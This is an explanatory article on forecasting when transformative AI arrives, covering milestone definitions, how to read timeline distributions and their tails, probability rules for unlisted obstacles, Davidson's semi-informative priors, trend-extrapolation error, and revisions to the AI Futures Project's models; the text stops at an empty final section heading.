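# Unknown unknowns and tail scenarios in forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

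## What an AI timeline forecast says, and what its tails are

An AI timeline forecast estimates how long artificial intelligence will take to reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Nobody has the evidence to name a year, so careful forecasters spread their probability over many possible years, producing a timeline distribution. The middle of this distribution usually lies in the next decade or two. The tails are the periods at either end to which the forecaster gives a low probability. In the early tail, AI transforms the world within a year or so, and in the late tail, the change takes several decades or never comes.

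Single dates get most of the attention. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the two forecasts and concludes from experts' lasting disagreement that everyone should hold a broad distribution over arrival dates. However, Amodei's and Erdil's dates differ partly because they are for different events.

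### The event and its definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known milestone and the most loosely defined. It means, roughly, an AI that can do almost everything. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualified as AGI, and anyone who accepts that has no date left to forecast. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, as AI that changes civilisation. Ord defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it. His median forecast for it is 2038.

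The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely dropped the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones. Two of them matter most here. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than the AI. TED-AI, or Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because "virtually all" is open to interpretation, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds a test. If the system were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

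The Superhuman AI Researcher lies between the two and can choose and interpret experiments as well as write the code for them. The dates get later as the definitions broaden, because programming is one part of AI research and AI research is one part of cognitive work. At the turn of 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median for TED-AI at that time as January 2035, two and a half years later. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the automation of 99% of AI research and development as its headline milestone.

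Other people mean an outcome rather than an ability. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several outcomes that people call "timelines" in conversation, including the first large impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the result, and a visible takeover by AI. A forecast of any of these has to add the time between building a system and the system having that effect. Comparing two forecasts without checking which milestone each uses can therefore make them seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement.

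### Reading a distribution

A percentile is the date by which the forecaster's probability of arrival reaches a given level. If the 10th percentile is 2027, the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival by then. The median is the 50th percentile. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 10% chance on each side. The mode is the most likely year, and it can lie well before the median. The hazard rate is the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year, such as 2036, if it has not arrived by the end of the year before.

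Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI, as Ord reads it in his Forethought essay, shows how far apart these numbers can be. Kokotajlo is a lead author of *AI 2027* and a prominent voice for short timelines. This is a past forecast, used here to show how to read the curve. By 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, had moved to a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, as reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

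In the March 2026 reading, the mode is 2028, the median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Although 2028 is the most likely year, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. Ord also divides the distribution into US presidential terms, and his figures can be used to calculate an average hazard rate for each term, counting from March 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival | Total by the end of the period | Average hazard rate per year |
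|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | about 10% |
| After January 2037, or never | 24% | 100% | 6% or less, up to 2050 |

The last column shows that the hazard rate climbs and then falls, which can't be seen from the median alone. Someone who holds this distribution and reaches January 2033 without TED-AI has 37 percentage points of probability left, only 13 of which fall in the next four years. The median of the remaining probability is then beyond 2037, further away than the original median was in 2026. A long wait counts as evidence that the problem is harder than it looked, so a forecaster whose median is only four years away can still have a tail that lasts decades. A constant hazard rate with the same four-year median would leave barely 1% after twenty-five years,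 whereas Kokotajlo leaves about 10%.

Ord points out that people who hear a median of "four years" take it to mean three to five. Kokotajlo's view was closer to "it could be next year, or six presidential terms from now", with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range. Several newspapers made a related mistake in January 2026, when they reported that the *AI 2027* team had moved its forecast later. As the AI Futures Project complained, they had compared the mode of an old forecast with the date that a new model produces when every input takes its median value. That date is not the median of the new model's distribution either, because the inputs combine in ways that do not average out.

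The forecaster also knows the far end of the curve least precisely. In the December 2025 post that introduced the model, Kokotajlo gave "say" 6% for no AGI by 2050, but a 90th percentile after 2050 implies more than 10%. He may have changed his mind since, or meant something looser by AGI than by TED-AI. The difference would be trivial near the median, but it nearly doubles the probability in the late tail.

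### Why the late side is longer

Nearly all these distributions rise steeply on the left and fall slowly on the right. Ord finds this shape in 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, even though their medians were far apart, and he thinks everyone's distribution should look roughly like that. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder, the 10th percentile is mid-2027, five years before the median of mid-2032, and the 90th is 2085, more than fifty years after the median.

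The late tail is longer partly because arrival cannot come earlier than today, while nothing limits how late it can be. Misjudging the speed of progress also shifts the date more when progress is slower than expected than when it is faster by the same amount. Suppose the milestone is six years away at the present speed. If progress turns out 50% faster, it comes in four years, two years early. If progress turns out 50% slower, it comes in twelve years, six years late. This imbalance grows with the size of the error. A forecaster who also gives some probability to "never" cannot calculate an average arrival date, which is why forecasters use the median instead.

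The early tail is short, but there is a mechanism that could produce it. AI systems already help write the software used to build their successors. If they take over the research entirely, each improvement could make the next one quicker, and progress could keep speeding up without more hardware. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. Kokotajlo had it partly in mind in December 2025, when he widened his distribution in both directions and gave about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026.

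### Time horizon and effective compute

The models that produce these distributions often use time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task an AI can complete, where length means the time a skilled human would need. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take such a person an hour, though the AI itself may take more or less time. The tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that this makes the systems look more capable than they are, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons for messy everyday work.

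Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a system, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles the computation and also finds methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Checking that the result is the same requires a measure of ability, so effective compute is only as reliable as the benchmark behind it. The AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then projects when a leading company will have that much. It originally used time horizons to make the first estimate.

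### What a forecaster can be wrong about

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model, assuming the model itself is right. One such number in the AI Futures Model is the time horizon an AI must reach to count as an Automated Coder. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this horizon from three years to one, at 80% success, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that AI time horizons were doubling every four months, so the cut alone moves the forecast date about half a year earlier. Forecasters handle this kind of doubt by running the model thousands of times with different plausible values and collecting the resulting dates.

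Running a model more times doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Uncertainty about the form is called model uncertainty. Kokotajlo prefers a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, because he expects AI eventually to beat humans at tasks of every length, and a curve with equal doubling times never reaches that point. In December 2025 he tried equal doubling times and kept his other numbers the same, which moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Both curves can fit the data to date, because they look much alike until near the end. A forecaster can build several models and weight them, but this covers only the alternatives that somebody has thought of.

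Unknown unknowns are factors that would change a forecast but that the forecaster has not thought of, so they can be identified only in hindsight. For example, until shortly before August 2026 the AI Futures Model left out the time companies need to retrain a system before they can benefit from a better algorithm. Adding that step slowed the model's intelligence explosion somewhat. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions the omission as a reason to suspect others like it, and co-author Brendan Halstead lists "unknown unknowns" among his grounds for moving the median later, which he has to do by judgment. Changing a model's output to allow for what the model leaves out is an outside-the-model adjustment, and the AI Futures team calls the resulting forecast its "all-things-considered" view.

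### How arrival could be late

A late date can come about in quite different ways, and the evidence for each is different.

Progress may continue at its present pace but have further to go. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or one hundred years. The second figure is 1,200 times the first, but if the time horizon doubles every four months, reaching it takes only about three and a half years longer. With steady exponential progress, even a very large error in the required horizon changes the arrival date relatively little, so this scenario leads to arrival in the 2050s only if the trend never reaches the required level. That is possible, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

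A slowdown lengthens the wait much more. Progress slows because the supply of chips, electricity, investment and skilled staff stops growing as fast. If each doubling takes sixteen months instead of four, progress that would have taken four years takes sixteen. A slowdown should show up in measurements before the milestone's expected date, although a few months of data may not be enough to tell it from noise.

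An interruption comes from outside the technology, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, a government ban on large training runs, or an agreement among the companies to stop. Forecasters can't predict one from measurements of progress, because progress can continue at its usual rate until the interruption begins. The length of the delay depends on politics and on how quickly the industry recovers.

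It is often hard to tell whether a published late tail includes interruptions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures documentation implied that its forecasters allowed for non-technical delays, but some of them assumed there would be none. Since then they have forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's 24% for the years after January 2037 dates from before that change, so it can't be read as an estimate of technical difficulty alone. Readers of the newer forecasts have to add the chance of an interruption separately.

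How much probability should a forecaster reserve for obstacles that nobody has listed, and can probability theory supply a figure? When forecasters have adjusted their models by hand, did they move in the right direction? Will growth in computing power end before AI can automate AI research, and how likely is a war, a law or a pause long enough to matter? Do the measurements of late 2026 show progress slowing, holding steady or speeding up? Were the tails of earlier forecasts wide enough to contain what happened? The answers affect estimates of total risk as well as dates. The probability of catastrophe given arrival at a stated time, called the conditional risk, may differ between 2027 and 2050. If it does, moving ten percentage points of probability from one tail to the other changes the total risk even if the median stays the same.

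## Probability theory for obstacles nobody has listed

A forecaster who suspects that a model has left something out needs to decide how far to adjust its result. Probability theory has rules for this, but each requires at least one number that must come from judgment or from the record of similar cases. The rules are still useful because they show which number matters most and how far a bad guess would throw off the forecast.

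### When the model itself may be wrong

The probability that comes out of a model assumes that the model is sound. In a paper on rare disasters, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that drops the assumption:

P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety model puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of an accident is 1%. The case in which the model is right adds almost exactly one in a million to the overall probability, and the case in which it is wrong adds a thousandth of 1%, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong. Refining the model until its own figure fell to one in a hundred million would only bring the total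 down to about 10 in a million.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with how often scientific journals retract papers. The raw retraction rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but they cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of flawed arguments, because journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a serious flaw. They also divide soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory, an adequate model built from it, and correct calculations. A forecaster who is 95% sure of each part should be only about 86% sure of the whole. AI timeline models are likely to be flawed more often than biomedical papers, because they describe something that has never happened and their makers change them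 every few months.

Timeline probabilities are also much larger than one in a million, which changes the formula's effect. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2033 and a 2% chance of arrival after 2060. The forecaster sees a 20% chance that the model is badly flawed, and in that case would put these probabilities at 40% and 30%. The chance of arrival by 2033 then falls from 50% to 48%, so the median hardly moves, but the chance of arrival after 2060 almost quadruples, from 2% to 7.6%.

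Doubt about a model tends to fatten both tails of a narrow forecast, even when the forecaster has no idea which way the model is wrong. This is because almost any alternative to a probability near zero is higher, and almost any alternative to one near 100% is lower. Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a probability as raise it in the middle of the range.

### The catch-all hypothesis

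In the timeline example, the 30% for late arrival under a flawed model was invented, and it largely determined the result. There is no obvious way to choose a better number, because "the model is flawed" rejects one description of the world without supplying another. Philosophers call such a hypothesis a catch-all. It means "something not on my list", and it lets the probabilities add up to 100% when the list may be incomplete.

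The difficulty comes when the forecaster has to update on evidence. Under Bayes's rule, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, a forecaster might give 60% to the present trend continuing, 30% to a slowdown caused by scarce computing power, and 10% to something unlisted. Progress then stays on trend for a year. The forecaster thinks this had an 80% chance if the trend was going to continue and a 40% chance if computing power was already running short.

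To update on a year of good progress, a forecaster has to estimate how likely that year would have been under the catch-all hypothesis, "something unlisted". This is hard to estimate because some unlisted obstacles would have shown up by now and others would not begin for another two years. A likelihood of 10% lowers the catch-all's probability from 10% to under 2%, while a likelihood of 90% raises it to 13%. The same year can therefore count for or against unlisted obstacles, depending on a number that nobody can look up. The evidence can still rank the two listed hypotheses, but without showing whether the list is complete. Whatever likelihood the forecaster picks for the catch-all, the first hypothesis goes from twice as probable as the second to four times as probable.

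A related question is what to do when an unlisted possibility finally gets a name. Standard Bayesian theory has no answer, because its rule for learning covers only propositions to which a person has already given a probability. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the ratios between old probabilities should survive the discovery. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that were on the list already, and P⁺ stands for probability after the discovery, then:

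P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose a forecaster considers continued progress twice as likely as a chip shortage, then thinks of an obstacle that would exclude both. Under this rule, the forecaster takes probability from each in proportion, so continued progress remains twice as likely as a shortage. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new obstacle should receive, because the ratio is the same whether it gets 5% or 50%.

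The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the ratios between the probabilities of possibilities you had already considered should sometimes change. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not considered, that they may be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to ordinary friendship, although you had considered both from the start.

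Newly discovered obstacles to AI often work in the same way. When the AI Futures Project added the missing retraining step to its model, a very fast intelligence explosion became less likely relative to a slower one, and the group had already listed both. An obstacle matters because of what it obstructs, so learning of one usually changes the relative probabilities of outcomes already on the list.

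Defenders of the ratio rule can split such a discovery into two events. First the person notices the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, and then a separate act of learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two events to justify the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead divides the process into revising the set of possibilities and then extending probabilities to the revised set. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can test any rule for the second, including the ratio rule.

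This debate is mostly about what to do after a discovery, whereas a forecaster has to allow for discoveries that have not been made. Several philosophers have added a catch-all to their models to do this. Steele and Stefánsson describe one proposal with a single catch-all for the falsity of every theory so far, and another that reserves a non-zero probability for each theory that nobody has yet formulated. Karni and Vierø (2016) model a person who expects to learn something that is at present unimaginable. The person's degree of belief that this will happen affects their choices. For example, they might pay more for a plan that they can reverse. The theory can make this degree of belief consistent with the person's other beliefs and choices, but it can't show whether 5% or 40% is the better figure. To judge that, a forecaster needs a record of similar past cases.

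### Priors from ignorance

The simplest record is the number of years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such counts two centuries ago. His rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

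*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) begins by applying Laplace's rule to AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. The field of AI dates from 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance that AGI arrives in the following year and about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2036.

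Davidson thinks this is much too high. Before any failures, the same rule gives a 50% chance that researchers succeed in their first year and a 91% chance that they succeed within ten. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%, although nothing about the research has changed. His own formula keeps Laplace's structure but lets the forecaster choose the starting point:

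P(success in the next trial) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. The quantity v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and he usually sets it to 1. Laplace's rule is the special case with N = 2 and v = 1. With Davidson's central choice of N = 300, 64 years without success lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and six more would lower it only to 1/370. The change is small because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. With these values, the probability of AGI by 2036 comes to about 4%.

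The result therefore depends mainly on N, which Davidson takes from reference classes, or groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He considers the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to develop. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. From this class he draws an optimistic first-trial probability of 1/50 and a conservative one of 1/300, partly because his list contains only successes. Famous mathematical conjectures have the best data and give about 1/170, but he doubts that proving a theorem has much in common with building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare, which suggests an upper limit of 1/130. Moving from 1/50 to 1/300 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 12% to about 4%.

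The date at which the count begins matters less, unless the first-trial probability is high or the date is very early. Davidson's figures for AGI by 2036 show both effects:

| First-trial probability | Count from 2000 | Count from 1956 | Count from 1650 | Count from 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
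| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Computing power comparable with the human brain became affordable around 2000, and philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650. The last column is there to address the objection that people have always tried to automate their work, but it gives a year in the Bronze Age as much weight as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weights each year by how much technological progress it saw, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 trials, and the 0.22% in the third row becomes 3.1%.

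If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work AI researchers have done, rather than a year, Davidson's central probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, because the field has been growing unusually fast. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest system, the figure is 15%. He combines these versions, adds a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. For 2100 his central figure is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%, so even the high end leaves most of the probability on AGI arriving after 2100 or never.

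A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of Davidson's work, objects that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, and therefore no sensible probability of success on that trial. Davidson's report already contains a partial reply. The trials are a convenient way to build a distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, and one could write down the same distribution directly without assuming any trials took place. However, the distribution still needs a starting point, which Davidson chooses using evidence he calls fairly weak.

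The framework also leaves out what existing AI systems can do. In 2021, Davidson thought that including this would lower the probability for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. For the AI Futures forecasters in November 2026, the same kind of evidence pointed strongly to a higher probability. Davidson's 8% is best used as a rough estimate to fall back on if the evidence from current systems turns out to be misleading.

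### How long trends last

In Davidson's formula the hazard rate falls with each failure, so a long wait makes a longer one more likely. Books in print and buildings often behave similarly, in that the ones that have lasted longest tend to have the most time left. This pattern is known as the Lindy effect. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out a version in which the median remaining life always equals the present age:

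S(t) = t₀ / t

In one model, the probability that a trend reaches a given total age is its present age divided by that total age. A trend that has run for seven years therefore has a one-half chance of reaching fourteen and a one-third chance of reaching twenty-one. In a rival model, the average remaining life equals the present age. This squares the fraction, so the chances become one-quarter and one-ninth. The two models can't both be right about the same trend, and the choice between them makes a large difference in the tail.

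Ord shows that the effect can appear even if nothing gets sturdier with age. If a trend has a constant but unknown yearly chance of breaking, each year it survives is evidence that the chance is low, so its expected remaining life goes up. If all rates from zero to some maximum are equally likely at the start, the long-run result is the t₀/t rule. Laplace's rule is the version of this rule for separate trials.

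The derivation also shows when the rule fails. The effect fades if the forecaster knows that the yearly chance of breaking exceeds some minimum, and it disappears if that chance grows exponentially, as the chance of death does in old age. The chance of breaking could grow this way for a trend that depends on exponentially growing spending. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes a similar criticism of the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who reached the same rule by assuming that we observe things at a typical moment in their lifetimes. Gott's rule leaves out any knowledge of how long such things usually last, which belongs in the prior.

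For AI, a further difficulty is that the rule doesn't specify what to measure, and the choice changes the forecast. The absence of AGI has lasted about seventy years, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another seventy, which favours the late tail. A forecaster could instead apply the rule to the seven-year-old exponential trend in time horizon, which would have an even chance of continuing for another seven years. At one doubling every four months, that is twenty-one doublings, or a factor of about two million, which makes arrival within a decade look likely. A reader's comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* describes a third option, counting people instead of years. If the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially, a typical one of them lives shortly before AGI arrives, which suggests an early date.

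Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, take a more empirical approach. They placed themselves at past dates, forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a steady average amount each year, plus a random shock that later years do not undo. To make a forecast, they measure the average fall over the last m years and extend it for another τ years. The expected squared error is:

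(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is in units of the technology's usual year-to-year noise. The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time and would cause errors even if the average rate were known perfectly. The term τ²/m comes from measuring the average rate imperfectly, which adds the same mistake to every future year. The fraction at the front corrects for estimating the noise from a short record, and it approaches 1 as m grows. With five years of data, the squared error is 2.4 one year ahead, 20 five years ahead and 60 ten years ahead. The typical error, which is the square root, therefore rises from about 1.5 units to 4.5 and then 7.7. Once the forecast horizon is longer than the data record, the second term is the larger one, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

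Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years. After they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors for very different technologies fitted the same distribution. Although the data include several sharp breaks in trend, Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than the formula implies. For these technologies, the noise in the past data was a good guide to the combined effect of obstacles, even if nobody had listed them in advance.

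Their selection of technologies makes this result somewhat too reassuring. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive, so trends that stalled for good are under-represented. A forecaster who studies AI because it has been improving quickly selects in a similar way.

The formula can be used to roughly estimate the tails of an AI forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Among the fastest, the yearly noise is about three-quarters of the yearly improvement. Suppose AI behaves like them and a forecaster uses five years of data to place a milestone four years ahead. The typical error is then about three years' worth of progress in either direction. If AI makes seven years' worth of progress in those four years, it reaches the milestone after a little over two years. If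 it makes only one year's worth and continues at that pace, it takes sixteen years. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on costs, and a measure of AI ability may behave differently. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows how much ability the milestone requires, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance of being badly wrong if it fails independently of the first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend a trend over time, as in Moore's law, with forecasts based on Wright's law, in which costs fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Two models of AI progress that extend the same growth in computing power could easily fail together too,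 so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

### Whether the unforeseen delays or hastens

Long projects have a reputation for running late, and simple probability shows why they should. If a project has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 33%. A late step can delay everything after it, while finishing another step early may save no time. Any step the forecaster forgot to list lowers the chance further.

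People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones overran. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Experts can misjudge a whole industry in much the same way. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Both arguments lose some of their force when the forecast extends a trend. The planning fallacy affects people who list the tasks ahead and add up the time for each. A trend in AI ability already includes the effects of past delays that researchers didn't foresee, as well as their lucky breaks, so adding a standard allowance for delay would count those delays twice. A forecaster needs some reason to think that future obstacles will be worse than past ones to justify moving the date later.

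Davidson compared his framework with a model in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. The sequential model gave a much lower chance of success in the first decades of research, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two. By then, only one step may be left in the sequential model. After seventy years of research, the mere fact that AGI takes several steps is a weak reason to expect it later, though a specific step that nobody has begun would be a stronger one.

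The arithmetic reverses when there are several routes to the same goal, because only one has to work. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of success by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. A forecaster who has thought of only two will say 36%. An overlooked route can only bring the date forward, the opposite of an overlooked step. Routes to AI compete for the same chips and researchers, so they are probably far from independent, and a third route then adds less than this calculation suggests.

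Shortcuts can also come from outside the research. When Davidson counts trials by computing power, his result depends on how much companies will pay for a single training run. In one set of his estimates, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. A forecaster in 2021 who did not foresee a rush of investment would have predicted too late a date.

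These arguments leave the direction of adjustment open in general, but a particular forecaster can often work out which way to move. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2036 but admits a 20% chance that their reasoning is badly flawed, in which case they would fall back on Davidson's 8%. Their overall probability drops to about 74%. A sceptic who starts at 1%, with the same doubt and fallback, rises to 2.4%. The choice of fallback matters a good deal. If the first forecaster used 50% instead of 8%, out of respect for what current systems can do, their probability would drop only to 82%. For people with short timelines, unlisted factors therefore add mainly to the late tail under either fallback.

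## Forecasting models and the corrections made outside them

Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project has published its models' outputs alongside its authors' own forecasts. The difference between the two is the outside-the-model adjustment. Readers can therefore see how much each author allowed for what the model left out and compare it with later evidence. Most of the adjustments to the date of automated programming have moved it later.

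### Biological anchors

An older family of models compares how much computing power AGI needs with how much developers can afford. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how much it needs from the number of operations the human brain performs each second. According to the history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg settled on the late 2020s.

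Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, which is far more than it takes to run one. She projected growth in computing power and gains from better algorithms to find when the two together would meet that requirement. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

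Cotra spread her probability over several hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and reserved some for the possibility that all of them were too low. This catch-all concerns a single quantity, so its effect on the forecast is clear. If training takes more computation than any of the hypotheses allow, transformative AI arrives later.

The reserve does not protect against errors in the other direction. Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model estimated the requirement in the same way and also allowed for AI speeding up its own development. It originally pointed to 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with the newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Extra probability on a high requirement would have made the original forecast worse.

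### The models behind AI 2027

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from what AI systems could already do instead of reasoning from comparisons with the human brain. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario they published that April. As summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028.

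The models behind the scenario predict when a superhuman coder will arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A company with a superhuman coder could program as productively as if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked thirty times faster, and had thirty copies each. Two versions of the model gave median arrival dates in 2027 and 2028.

Lifland's own median was 2030, which he compares with a model output of December 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts, he chose a later date because he thought the model might be muddled, use a poor framework or leave things out, and because other methods seemed to point to later dates. His adjustment of about a year and a half therefore combined an allowance for unknown unknowns with ordinary evidence.

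In a long critique of the models, the pseudonymous blogger titotal then drew attention to the number that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, then take 39 months. Twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, take 53 months, and an infinite number take only 60. If every doubling took six months, ten would take 60 months and twenty would take 120.

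On the accelerating curve, the date depends almost entirely on the assumed acceleration, and hardly at all on how capable today's systems are or how capable a superhuman coder has to be. That acceleration is hard to check against a short record. The later AI Futures Model is sensitive to the same number. When one reader set it so that the doublings never got easier, the Automated Coder did not arrive in the model until 2042.

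Lifland disagreed with titotal about method but accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down ("downlift").

### Two faults and a five-year correction

When the team built a new model later that year, they identified two faults in the old one. The more serious was that it left out diminishing returns to software research. In the old model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast forever.

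Software improvements get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and a company's research effort doubles every year, so efficiency also doubles every year. AI then doubles the company's research effort on top of this growth. Over the next five years, the company makes almost six years' worth of progress, instead of the ten it would make without diminishing returns. The extra effort puts it about a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and the lead doesn't grow after that.

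The other fault was that the old model overestimated how much AI systems partway to a superhuman coder would speed up research. It gave a system halfway there in effective compute half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so if the final speed-up was sixteenfold, the halfway system provided a fourfold one. The new model uses much lower values for these intermediate systems. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes half of the difference to a bug in the old calculation and half to the team's choice of an optimistic method.

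With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The team breaks down this five-year shift roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the numbers, mostly for the growth of time horizon | about 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives (both faults) | about 2 years later |
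| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year later |

Lifland's April 2025 allowance was in the right direction but covered less than a third of these corrections. Most of the five years came from changes other than fixing the two faults. The old model treated researchers' labour as the only input to better software, and leaving out the computing power needed to run experiments mattered at least as much as the bug.

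### The adjustments of December 2025

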